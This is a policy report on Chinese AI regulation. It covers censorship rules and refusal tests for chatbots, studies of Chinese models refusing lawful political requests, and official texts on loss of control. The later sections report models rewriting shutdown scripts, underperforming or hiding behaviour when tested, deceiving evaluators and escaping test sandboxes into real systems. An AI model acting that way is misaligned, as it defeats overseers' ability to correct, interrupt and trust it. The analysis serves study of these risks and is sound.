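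| Party Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | Ministries, through the later plan | Guidance for planners, not law | AI as one emerging field of national security |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force January 2026 | Internet regulator coordinates | A general duty on the state | Unspecified risks |
| Planning agency's promise, November 2026 | Planning agency, with lawmakers | Nothing yet | Safety incidents and vulnerabilities |
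| Data agency's draft rules, November 2026 | National Data Administration | Nothing until the final version | Risks from AI companies' outputs, unclear liability for data |

The April 2025 study session is the most important source on the leadership's thinking, because Xi himself spoke there. At these two-hour meetings, the Politburo usually hears a lecture from an expert, and then the general secretary gives his views. An anonymous author in ChinaTalk explains that preparation can take three months and include up to three rehearsals, so the lecturer is unlikely to say anything unexpected.

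Xinhua's Chinese summary gives the topic as strengthening AI's "development and supervision" (发展和监管) and puts most of the material on development first. Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, make good use of China's data and large market, and improve the institutions that supervise AI. He also called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which was the closest he had come to describing what a supervision system would do. A ChinaTalk article describes this call as much more specific than the 2024 clause.

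The same author noticed a resemblance to documents that a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, had circulated at the Paris AI summit earlier that year. The association's priorities included setting early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Xi did not specify the risks he called unprecedented, but if his advisers took the term "early warning" from the association, they may have had similar dangers in mind. This is plausible because some of the scientists and scholars closest to the leadership are worried about extreme risks. But "early warning" is also a standard term in Chinese emergency management, and the guide's question 95 uses it for national security risks in general.

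In February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, revised the national emergency plan and listed AI safety alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. The revision applies the logic of item 51 to the government's practical preparations. Under such a plan, officials must be ready for an accident, but AI companies aren't obliged to prevent one.

The Party's Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) are broader. They call for stronger governance of AI through laws, policies, rules for its use and ethical guidelines, and they include AI among the emerging fields in which the state should build up its national security capacity. Their passage on culture repeats the 2024 demand for integrated management of news, propaganda and online opinion but no longer mentions generative AI. The content rules were well established by then and hardly needed a fresh mandate,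 so the omission doesn't mean that the censors had lost interest.

The amended Cybersecurity Law gave AI supervision a basis in statute. Its new article on AI commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. These last items closely resemble the 2024 promise and are legally binding, but they bind only the state. The article does not require any developer to test a model for a particular danger or to shut one down.

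### The planning agency's promise of a law

Such duties would naturally belong in a comprehensive AI law, which officials have been promising for years. Concordia AI records that in May 2024 the State Council listed an AI law as "under preparation" for submission to the legislature. Two months later, a legislative official signalled that lawmakers would move in small steps and preferred to apply existing rules flexibly. Colville uses the Chinese term for this approach, "small incisions" (小切口法), and contrasts it with the EU's single AI Act.

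The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has recently sounded more eager. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, spoke at a press conference on 31 July 2026, and the technology news site IT之家 reported in its headline that the agency had promised faster work on an "AI Law". The agency repeated the promise on 3 November. Caixin described the planned legislation as "foundational" and "comprehensive" and noted that China still had no unified national law on AI.

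The November announcement also included AI safety standards. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news digest drawing on Bloomberg and other reports, the standards are to apply from development through deployment, and the legislation is to cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Rules that start at development could apply to a dangerous model while a company is still building it, whereas the chatbot rules apply only once a company wants to offer a model to the public. The reports gave no timetable.

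AiSeek adds that the plans have been called among the most comprehensive efforts aimed at AI that might escape human control. That description seems to come from the coverage, not from Chinese officials. If officials had used it for the standards, it would be an important step towards the catastrophe reading. In Sina Finance's report of the press conference, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the agency's high-technology department, referred to several AI safety incidents around the world that year and said a Chinese model had recently helped to deal with an international emergency. Wang also called for countries to share warnings and vulnerability reports. This is a practical concern with accidents and attacks that cross borders. It could include systems that escape control, but Wang didn't single them out, and described the problem as one for all countries, not for any particular government.

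The planning agency is also an odd choice to oversee AI safety, because its main job is to promote growth. Caijing reported that at the same press conference Wang promoted the use of AI in mining, work at heights and disaster relief, and promised trial centres to help manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine adopt it. An agency responsible for both growth and safety will probably favour rules that companies can accept. Those rules needn't be weak, because an industry that expects a clear law may invest more confidently than one that fears a sudden crackdown.

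### What exists in December 2026

Several agencies each run part of the supervision system, with no single regulator in charge. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (Yan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had overseen nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026 and was organising ethics reviews in several cities. The market regulator works on standards for use abroad. The risks it names in Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) are deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, meaning the corruption of their training data. The National Data Administration published its own draft on 26 November, which is still open for public comment. Xinhua counts twelve measures in the draft, including a mechanism to control risks from the output of AI companies' systems.

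Standards are easier to issue than laws, and experts can revise them as the technology changes. They also tend to be voluntary. Concordia classifies the documents from the internet regulator's standards committee as voluntary, including a January 2025 list of planned standards on loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks. A company that ignored such a standard would not necessarily be fined, but it would risk its reputation and perhaps its relations with officials.

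The strongest check on developers is the registration required since 2023 for public chatbots and image generators. Regulators get access to the model before its release, and both provincial and national offices must approve it. They had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024. But this procedure predates the Third Plenum and mostly tests for forbidden content, discrimination and similar problems. The state's strongest power over individual models therefore still comes from the generative AI track, which the leadership wanted to improve, rather than from the safety supervision system it wanted to build.

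An April 2025 ChinaTalk article said that the plenum's promise had "yet to bear any substantive fruit", apart from the association that went to Paris. That would be too harsh now, because AI supervision has a basis in law, emergency planners have to take AI into account, and the ministries have produced a large body of standards. But China still lacks a comprehensive AI law, a lead regulator for dangerous AI, and any general requirement that developers show a powerful model to be controllable before they train or use it.

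Some of the delay has technical causes. In a January 2026 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, wrote that defences for AI safety were still exploratory, that testing was getting harder, and that older management methods did not fit the technology well. No country has solved these problems. The Party's own deadline is 2029.

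## How political security becomes a rule for AI output in China

China's chatbot rules name threats to the regime far more openly than the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety does. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to show that the chatbot won't encourage people to overthrow the political system. Regulators have turned that demand into lists, question banks and percentages, which show fairly precisely what political security requires of an AI model.

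### The 2023 measures

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government agencies, led by the internet regulator, issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve from prosperity to friendliness. It then bans several kinds of content that other laws already prohibit, beginning with incitement to subvert state power or overturn the socialist system. These two bans match the two halves of the white paper's definition of political security. An unofficial translation has "national sovereignty" where the Chinese term (国家政权) means state power. Terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information come later in the same paragraph, and discrimination and privacy have their own paragraphs.

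An earlier draft was stricter in most respects. Singer and Sheehan write in their July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that it required companies to ensure that all training data and output were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected in print and Baidu lobbied quietly. The final text requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy.

The drafters gave up much less on politics. The *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* would have banned content that "may upset economic order or social order", and the final version dropped that phrase. But it kept the ban on subversion and also banned content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. The drafters were apparently unwilling to drop the ban on subversion even when Chinese companies badly needed room to catch up with ChatGPT.

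A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model to prevent it and report it to the authorities. Regulators can suspend the service in serious cases, and can have foreign services blocked. Under Article 17, services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. This stricter treatment depends on a service's influence over the public, regardless of the model's capability. It applies to a mediocre chatbot with a mass audience but not to a far more powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

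### Thirty-one risks

Companies check a model for subversion using a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), because the measures don't explain how to do it. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, which has been in force since 1 November 2025. Its drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

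The standard sorts 31 risks into five groups. The first lists eight violations of the core socialist values, starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Harm to national security or the national image is second and separatism third, ahead of terrorism and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination (nine risks), commercial violations (five), harm to other people's rights, including danger to their physical or mental health (seven), and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine (two). None of the 31 risks involves a model deceiving its developers or resisting shutdown. The closest provision elsewhere in the standard is a requirement to inspect models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

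Screening starts before training. A company has to sample each source, such as a website, and may not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection and then filters everything that remains. Assessors check at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96 percent of these must be clean. They also check at least a tenth of the data by software, and 98 percent of that sample must be clean. The software relies partly on a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Companies should update the library weekly, which presumably helps them keep up with the news.

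The finished model is then tested with three sets of questions. The first covers all 31 risks and measures how often the model's answers avoid them. The second contains questions the model should refuse. The third contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

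A company could satisfy both demands by training its chatbot to answer political questions in the Party's own words. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots repeated authorised government language verbatim when asked about the legitimacy of the one-party state or its current leaders.

### Scoring a model

Suppose a company tests an imaginary chatbot, using the smallest samples the standard allows.

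| Test | Threshold | Result | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers checked by people | At least 90% clean | 931 of 1,000 clean | 93.1% | Pass |
| Answers checked by software | At least 90% clean | 948 of 1,000 clean | 94.8% | Pass |
| Questions it should refuse | At least 95% refused | 282 of 300 refused | 94.0% | Fail |
| Questions it should answer | At most 5% refused | 12 of 300 refused | 4.0% | Pass |

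The chatbot fails this part of the assessment because a model has to meet every threshold, and it fell three short of the 285 refusals needed on the third test. The company makes the filter stricter and tries again. The chatbot now refuses 291 of the forbidden questions (97 percent), but it fails again because it also refuses 18 of the permitted ones (6 percent), and the limit is 15.

The 95 percent threshold would have been hard to reach not long ago. In *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), a Chinese safety test, the best model refused about 70 percent of risky questions, although the questions were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

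Subversion comes first on the list, but questions about it carry no extra weight, so on the percentages alone a chatbot could pass while failing every one of them. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on subversion, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A chatbot that got all 25 wrong would still score 97.5 percent if it got the rest right. The refusal bank needs only 20 such questions out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A chatbot that answered all 12 would still have refused 96 percent of the sample if it refused the rest.

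No sensible company would try this, because the 2023 measures ban such content outright. The standard is also less strict than it appears. Its 90 percent threshold is in the main text, but the 95 and 5 percent thresholds are in an appendix marked "for reference". Companies still have good reason to meet them, because the standard is meant to support the filing process and officials do their own testing.

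### Testing and filing before release

Officials test models with batches of questions, many about political sensitivities and Xi Jinping, according to a press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. An employee of a company in Hangzhou said a special team from the internet regulator came to the office and "sat in our conference room to do the audit". The measures and the standard protect state power and the socialist system without naming Xi, but the tests seem to protect him as well.

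TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes a "cottage industry" of agencies that companies pay to prepare their chatbots for the test, much as tutors prepare students. It also describes a 2,000-question exam with a 95 percent refusal rule, but this merges two tests. The question bank for checking whether answers are clean must hold at least 2,000 questions, and the refusal rule applies to a different bank.

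According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications that only call a filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices. Each application has to display its model's name and the filing or registration number, so officials can trace a bad answer to the company behind it.

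After a model's release, companies must employ staff to monitor the quality of its output and must suspend service to users who repeatedly enter banned material. Even a model that runs offline on a phone must check its answers against a keyword library and keep logs.

### The fear that chatbots will make people doubt the Party

In the Wall Street Journal in late December 2025, Woo (2025) described these rules as extraordinary steps that Beijing was taking because it was concerned that AI could threaten Communist Party rule. The article, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, said that chatbots' "ability to think for themselves" could produce answers that "spur people to question party rule".

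In this account, that phrase refers to the danger of what readers come to believe, not to a machine with a will of its own. For example, a student might ask a chatbot trained partly on foreign websites about the Tiananmen massacre, get an accurate answer, and begin to doubt the Party. The company would still control the chatbot, since it could correct it or switch it off. A system that had escaped control could be dangerous without mentioning politics. The remedies Woo lists are filtering training data, testing for ideology before release, and labeling AI-generated content so it can be traced. These are sensible ways to deal with a chatbot like the student's, but they would do little against a system that hid its aims from its developers.

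The student's case also differs from the danger in Chen Yixin's 2026 article, where "hostile forces" use AI to spread rumours. The student is an ordinary person asking an honest question, and the model is helpful.

Woo infers from the regulations and from recent purges of online content that Beijing fears AI could threaten Party rule. The article quotes no official who says this, and the agencies Woo contacted didn't respond. Woo cites people "familiar with the government's thinking" only on a different point, that Beijing doesn't want to regulate so heavily that it falls behind the United States. Woo also cites the national emergency plan and Xi's warning of "unprecedented risks", but neither links those risks to the Party's hold on power. The inference is sound for chatbot answers, because Article 4 explicitly bans incitement to subversion, but it shouldn't be extended to everything Chinese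 leaders have said about AI risk.

The fear may be limited. Singer and Sheehan argue that an occasional slip about Taiwan or Tiananmen does not fundamentally threaten the Party's ideological control, because a chatbot answers one person at a time, whereas a social media post can reach millions. This is persuasive for occasional slips but less so for systematic ones, since a popular model could give the same unwelcome answer to millions of people separately. Even then, unless a screenshot went viral, none of them would know that the others had read it, which matters because people who might protest care a great deal about whether others will join them.

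### What Chinese models refuse

If regulators mainly feared organised protest, Chinese chatbots should be more cautious about helping people organise than about criticism. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models: four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American, and two small open-weight models, which anyone can download.

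The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. The same request was set in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, with only the city names and the word for the government changed. Some requests were for help with organising people and others only with expressing an opinion, and each kind came in versions for and against the government. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models refused in English.

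| Models | Set in China | Foreign democracy | Invented place | Organising | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

Kimi offered a practical plan when asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. General caution about politics would not explain this difference.

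The Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 42 percent of requests to express opposition to it. This suggests a system built to prevent crowds, not only to suppress criticism. It also fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

In Chinese, the models deflected more often than they refused, for instance by giving a heavily qualified answer or referring the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. The gap in outright refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was about 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English, but it did not disappear. Counting only refusals would therefore underestimate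 how often these models withhold help from Chinese speakers.

Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for political requests, but with only eight models, a difference that size could easily be due to chance. The comparison between places is much stronger evidence because each model is its own control.

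In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, a hundred times each. Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and topics that Chinese censors had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five non-Chinese models refused more than 3 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

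These models are old by now, but the pattern also appears in other models and on other kinds of questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that Chinese companies' models refuse more questions about Chinese political figures than about foreign ones, and that Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT often refuse to answer when prompted in Russian.

It is harder to say why the models behave this way. The law may require the refusals, companies may be more cautious than the law requires, or the models may have learned to refuse from their training data. Pan and Xu acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes, as do Liu and colleagues.

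There is some evidence for each. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was considerably smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the refusals correspond to government restrictions. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested, was released before the 2023 measures took effect, although its academic origins may also explain its openness.

Company caution probably adds to this. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and answer all others. The standard therefore doesn't require a model to refuse help with a lawful petition. Caution can also exist without Chinese law. The American models in the table refused almost a quarter of requests set in China and none set in a foreign democracy. PBS reported a similar result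 from a study in which ten commercial models, including ones from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, were less willing to criticise authorities in countries that punish such criticism.

The clearest evidence on training data comes from an experiment described by Fortune (2026). Researchers further trained an older Meta model on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, and its answers were then more favorable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. After 64,000 items, it described China as democratic. But Woo reports that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, so companies must add a good part of it after training.

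The three causes also overlap. Companies are cautious partly because regulators can shut them down, and Chinese training data lacks material that censors deleted years ago. The state would therefore have had a large part in the refusals even if a study traced all of them to training data.

### Does control tighten when leaders feel strong?

Singer and Sheehan expect the strictness of these rules to vary with the leadership's confidence. China's leaders use technology to promote growth when they think the country is technologically behind, and reassert ideological control when they feel strong. Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment paper divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

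| Period | Technological confidence | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, especially in facial recognition | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown on tech companies, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softened measures for generative AI |
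| From early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak | Early signs of tightening |

They consider the latest period unusual because confidence and the economy point in opposite directions for the first time, and they leave open which will prevail. Yet their account of the first period seems to describe an earlier divergence, with healthy growth, a sense of being behind, and light regulation. If that is a fair precedent, confidence matters more than growth, and controls should have tightened since 2025.

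During a campaign from April to July 2025, China's internet regulator reported that companies had improved their blocking of "politically sensitive and pornographic content" (Pan and Xu). Mandatory labels for AI-generated content followed in September and the national standard in November. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September 2026 another campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items, and that Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and Tencent's Yuanbao had tightened their review of training data and output.

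Much of this was not ideological, though. Xinhua lists the targets of the 2026 campaign as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. New rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026, and *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both chatbots withdrew user-created characters. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) links the withdrawal to worries that AI companions leave people socially isolated. A government could share that worry without fearing for its hold on power. Even the standard is weak evidence of a turn towards control after DeepSeek, because its drafters based it on a technical document from February 2024, when, by Singer and Sheehan's account, policy was still relatively relaxed.

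Approvals have also accelerated. Companies completed 238 filings in 2024, about 20 a month, and averaged about 43 a month from January 2025 to October 2026. Singer and Sheehan interpreted the earlier rise as a sign that regulators were increasingly sure they could control what models produce. That is plausible, but it complicates their theory that confidence in Chinese technology leads to stricter control, because the censors' confidence in their own methods apparently lets them approve more products.

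The events since July 2025 therefore support only the weaker claim that the state now regulates more of what AI services do. There is little sign that it has become stricter about politics in particular. It is also unclear whether confidence caused the wider regulation. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people now use these products, so regulators would have had more fraud, impersonation and unsuitable content to deal with whether or not DeepSeek had made the leadership more confident.

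## Loss of control in Chinese official texts

Chinese officials have written about AI models that deceive their developers or resist shutdown, but the standard that companies use when they file a chatbot has no test for such behavior. A standards committee has described loss of control in successive versions of a voluntary framework, and the internet regulator has issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Xi has spoken publicly about preventing loss of control, and the Party's theory journal has printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival.

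| Date | Text | What might go wrong | What is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Future AI copies itself and seeks power | Human control |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Human control |
| After September 2025 | Expert commentary on version 2.0 | AI "breaks loose" | Human survival and development |
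| May 2026 | Guidelines for AI agents | Agents behave improperly | Users' final say over their agents |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | "Loss of control", with no details | The common security of all countries |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI improves itself; agents disobey | The public, society, national security, human survival |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | AI develops goals that people did not expect | Human survival |

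None of these passages names the Party, state power or Xi as being in danger. National security is mentioned once, and Chinese doctrine defines it to include the Party's rule, but the passage does not state that connection.

### The first two versions of the framework

TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that works under the internet regulator's guidance, published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI rules, classes this version as a document mainly for private companies, not for the government. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares it to a "declaration" because it mostly set out goals and principles.

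The framework does not rule out a future in which AI obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks external power. Such a system might then compete with humans for control. The Reuters report in The Straits Times identifies this as the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese AI safety framework.

Western AI risk researchers would recognise the scenario, which sets the machine against people in general and involves no hostile state or dissident. But the committee did not build much on it. The English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2025), published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, has four governing principles, the last on international cooperation. The committee added a principle about loss of control only in the next version.

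The committee released that version on 15 September 2025. It adds that AI might undergo a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. A sudden leap would be considerably harder to regulate than gradual improvement, during which officials can watch for early signs and tighten the rules. After a leap, they might be relying on tests designed for a much weaker system. The new version also adds a fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

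Geopolitechs attributes the new version to a year of rapid change, in which chatbots developed into agents, small open-source models made AI easier to obtain, and brain-computer interfaces advanced. Sheehan and Singer found that the new version showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, while keeping the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

In its English-language summary of version 2.0, China Daily mentioned loss of control only after falling demand for labour and the electricity, land and water that computing centres use. It wrote that version 2.0 "even" warned of AI that becomes self-aware and tries to break free. The order suggests that the newspaper saw this as an extreme possibility, unlike the more ordinary social problems listed before it.

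The regulator's website later carried an expert's interpretation of the new principle. According to The Straits Times, the expert said the principle should guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, and referred to a scenario of "AI breaking loose". This goes further than the talk of competing for control, because people could lose control of a technology and still survive. An expert's commentary doesn't bind the regulator, but the regulator chose to publish it, and its most likely readers were the Chinese companies and officials who had to apply the framework.

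### Disobedient models in version 3.0

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week in Jinan. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee drafted it with research institutes and companies, including the regulator's technical support centre. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products.

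TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes disobedient AI as something that has already happened. It lists behaviour that "deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期) among the flaws of models themselves, along with invented facts and weak safeguards. According to the framework, a model trying to finish a task may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around its safety protections. It may even deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

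A box gives examples from industry reports. When users told some models to shut down, the models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were being tested and, to get a more favourable result, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others, trying to improve their test scores, broke out of an isolated environment and intruded into real systems. The box names no companies, but the last example closely matches a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

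According to the document, such behaviour makes it harder to control AI, to interrupt it and to trust safety tests. Unreliable tests are a problem for Chinese regulators, who rely heavily on testing before release. A model that recognises a test can pass it and then behave differently, and adding more questions to the question bank would not prevent this.

Another passage describes how an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, decide by itself to launch a cyberattack and carry it out. In serious cases, this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. By contrast, in Chen Yixin's list of AI risks, published a day earlier, a hostile country or organisation was behind every cyberattack.

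The preface says AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Wen Gao and a co-author warned about this process in 2021, when the subject was still mostly academic. The committee now treats the first half of this process, AI helping to improve AI, as already happening.

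The first principle tells officials to act promptly against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. It covers every kind of AI risk, so it doesn't establish which of these four loss of control was thought to threaten. The introduction to the risk categories is more helpful because it describes AI that escapes human control as an extreme case of AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics. Placing it there rather than with threats to political stability suggests that it wasn't seen as a political threat.

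The principles do not suggest that China should slow down AI development. They call promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under supervision and make mistakes. On catastrophic risks, they promise only to study principles that countries might agree on. This is a modest response to a danger that might cause human extinction, though a standards committee has little power to order anything more drastic.

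Chinese state media presented the framework as a matter of compliance. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's support centre calls for better tests of training data for poisoning, of open-source components for backdoors, and of the strength of safeguards. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped draft the framework, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Neither mentions models that refuse to shut down, and the report does not mention human survival.

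The committee published the Chinese text and an English translation in one document. In the Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) takes the translation as a sign that Beijing was "clearly" aiming at Western readers. It probably was, in part, but the passages on shutdown, self-improvement and human survival are also in the Chinese text, so they can't be there only for foreigners. The state broadcaster's report is better evidence of what officials wanted Chinese companies to do first, which was to test their products and keep their paperwork in order.

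### What developers of agents have to do

The framework describes to companies what might go wrong, while the guidelines for AI agents, which the internet regulator and other agencies jointly issued in May 2026, are closer to instructions. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents.

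Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on its servers, and the agent starts deleting backups. The monitoring software first has to detect that this is not a routine clean-up. A person or another program must then be able to interrupt the agent and cut off its access to the remaining files. Finally, the company needs a way to restore the deleted files. Each step depends on the one before, since nobody can interrupt an agent whose behaviour looks normal.

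Users should also keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. In the example, the agent might have to ask permission before deleting anything permanently. The rule is sensible but will be hard to apply strictly, because people use agents mainly to avoid making every decision themselves, and they may stop reading the requests after approving many harmless ones.

The guidelines name four security risks: data poisoning, manipulated algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control". Listed with the other three, loss of control sounds like a malfunction that an engineer could fix. The remedies fit that meaning, since recovery makes sense when people can still repair the damage. But restoring backups would not regain control of a system that had copied itself onto computers in other countries. Chinese officials use the same phrase for both cases, so a regulator who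 promises to prevent loss of control may be promising much less than the framework's scenario would require.

Still, practical measures against small failures could help against large ones. A developer who can reliably detect when an agent takes permissions it was never given would also catch one of the first steps in the framework's scenario. Such detection would be useful even if no extreme scenario ever happened, which makes it easier to ask of companies.

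Open models are a harder case because people can run their own copies, and a developer can't block an agent running on someone else's computer. Version 3.0 acknowledges that users may remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that nobody can update or repair every copy. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic advocates, but its standards allow developers to commission outside assessments and anticipate that independent researchers will test open models. If such testing finds a flaw, the copies that already contain it still can't be recalled.

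### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke on 17 July 2026 at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which included a high-level meeting on AI governance. In the English version quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he said that because AI was advancing at "a staggering speed", countries had to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

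The phrase "human control" had appeared in Chinese policy since at least the science ministry committee's norms of 2021. "Loss of control" is more specific because it names the failure that the measures should prevent, but it doesn't specify how Xi thought the failure would happen or how bad it might be. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, put this passage first in a list of encouraging Chinese statements, so Xi presumably hadn't warned of extinction.

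Xi told the conference that AI should promote common prosperity and protect "common security" (共同安全), meaning the security of all countries together. One would expect him to say this to foreign delegates whose cooperation he wanted. His call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response is harder to dismiss as diplomacy, because he had already made it to the Party's most senior members at the Politburo study session in April 2025. In Shanghai he connected those measures to human control.

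He also asked for close attention to AI's "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks. The framework uses the same two categories, and according to Wen, version 2.0 added the second. Xi's speechwriters had evidently picked up the experts' terms within a year.

The experts then took it up again with his authority behind it. The principle on loss of control in version 3.0 and the *Qiushi* essay published in November both include a nearly identical sentence about laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control. As with other fixed phrases, the repetition may show discipline more than separate concern. The additions to the sentence are more revealing. The committee added a mention of models that disable their own shutdown scripts, and *Qiushi* added a threat to human survival.

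### The *Qiushi* essay

Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, warns that humans could lose control of AI. *Qiushi* printed it in issue 22 of that year and put it online on 16 November. The essay first describes faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms whose mistakes could escalate a conflict. It then says that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, which it calls "even more alarming". During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), it says, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks to human survival might even appear.

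This is stronger than the 2024 framework because it describes signs of escape in the present tense, whereas the committee had written only about what it could not rule out in future. It also ranks the danger above criminal misuse and accidents in war, two risks that governments usually find easier to take seriously.

Qing Yuan presents the risks in this passage as threats to humanity, and explains that they all cross borders quickly and that no country can manage them alone. The essay does not mention the Communist Party's rule or political security. The closest thing to a political danger is fake content that stirs up public opinion in several countries, which Qing Yuan attributes to people using open-source tools.

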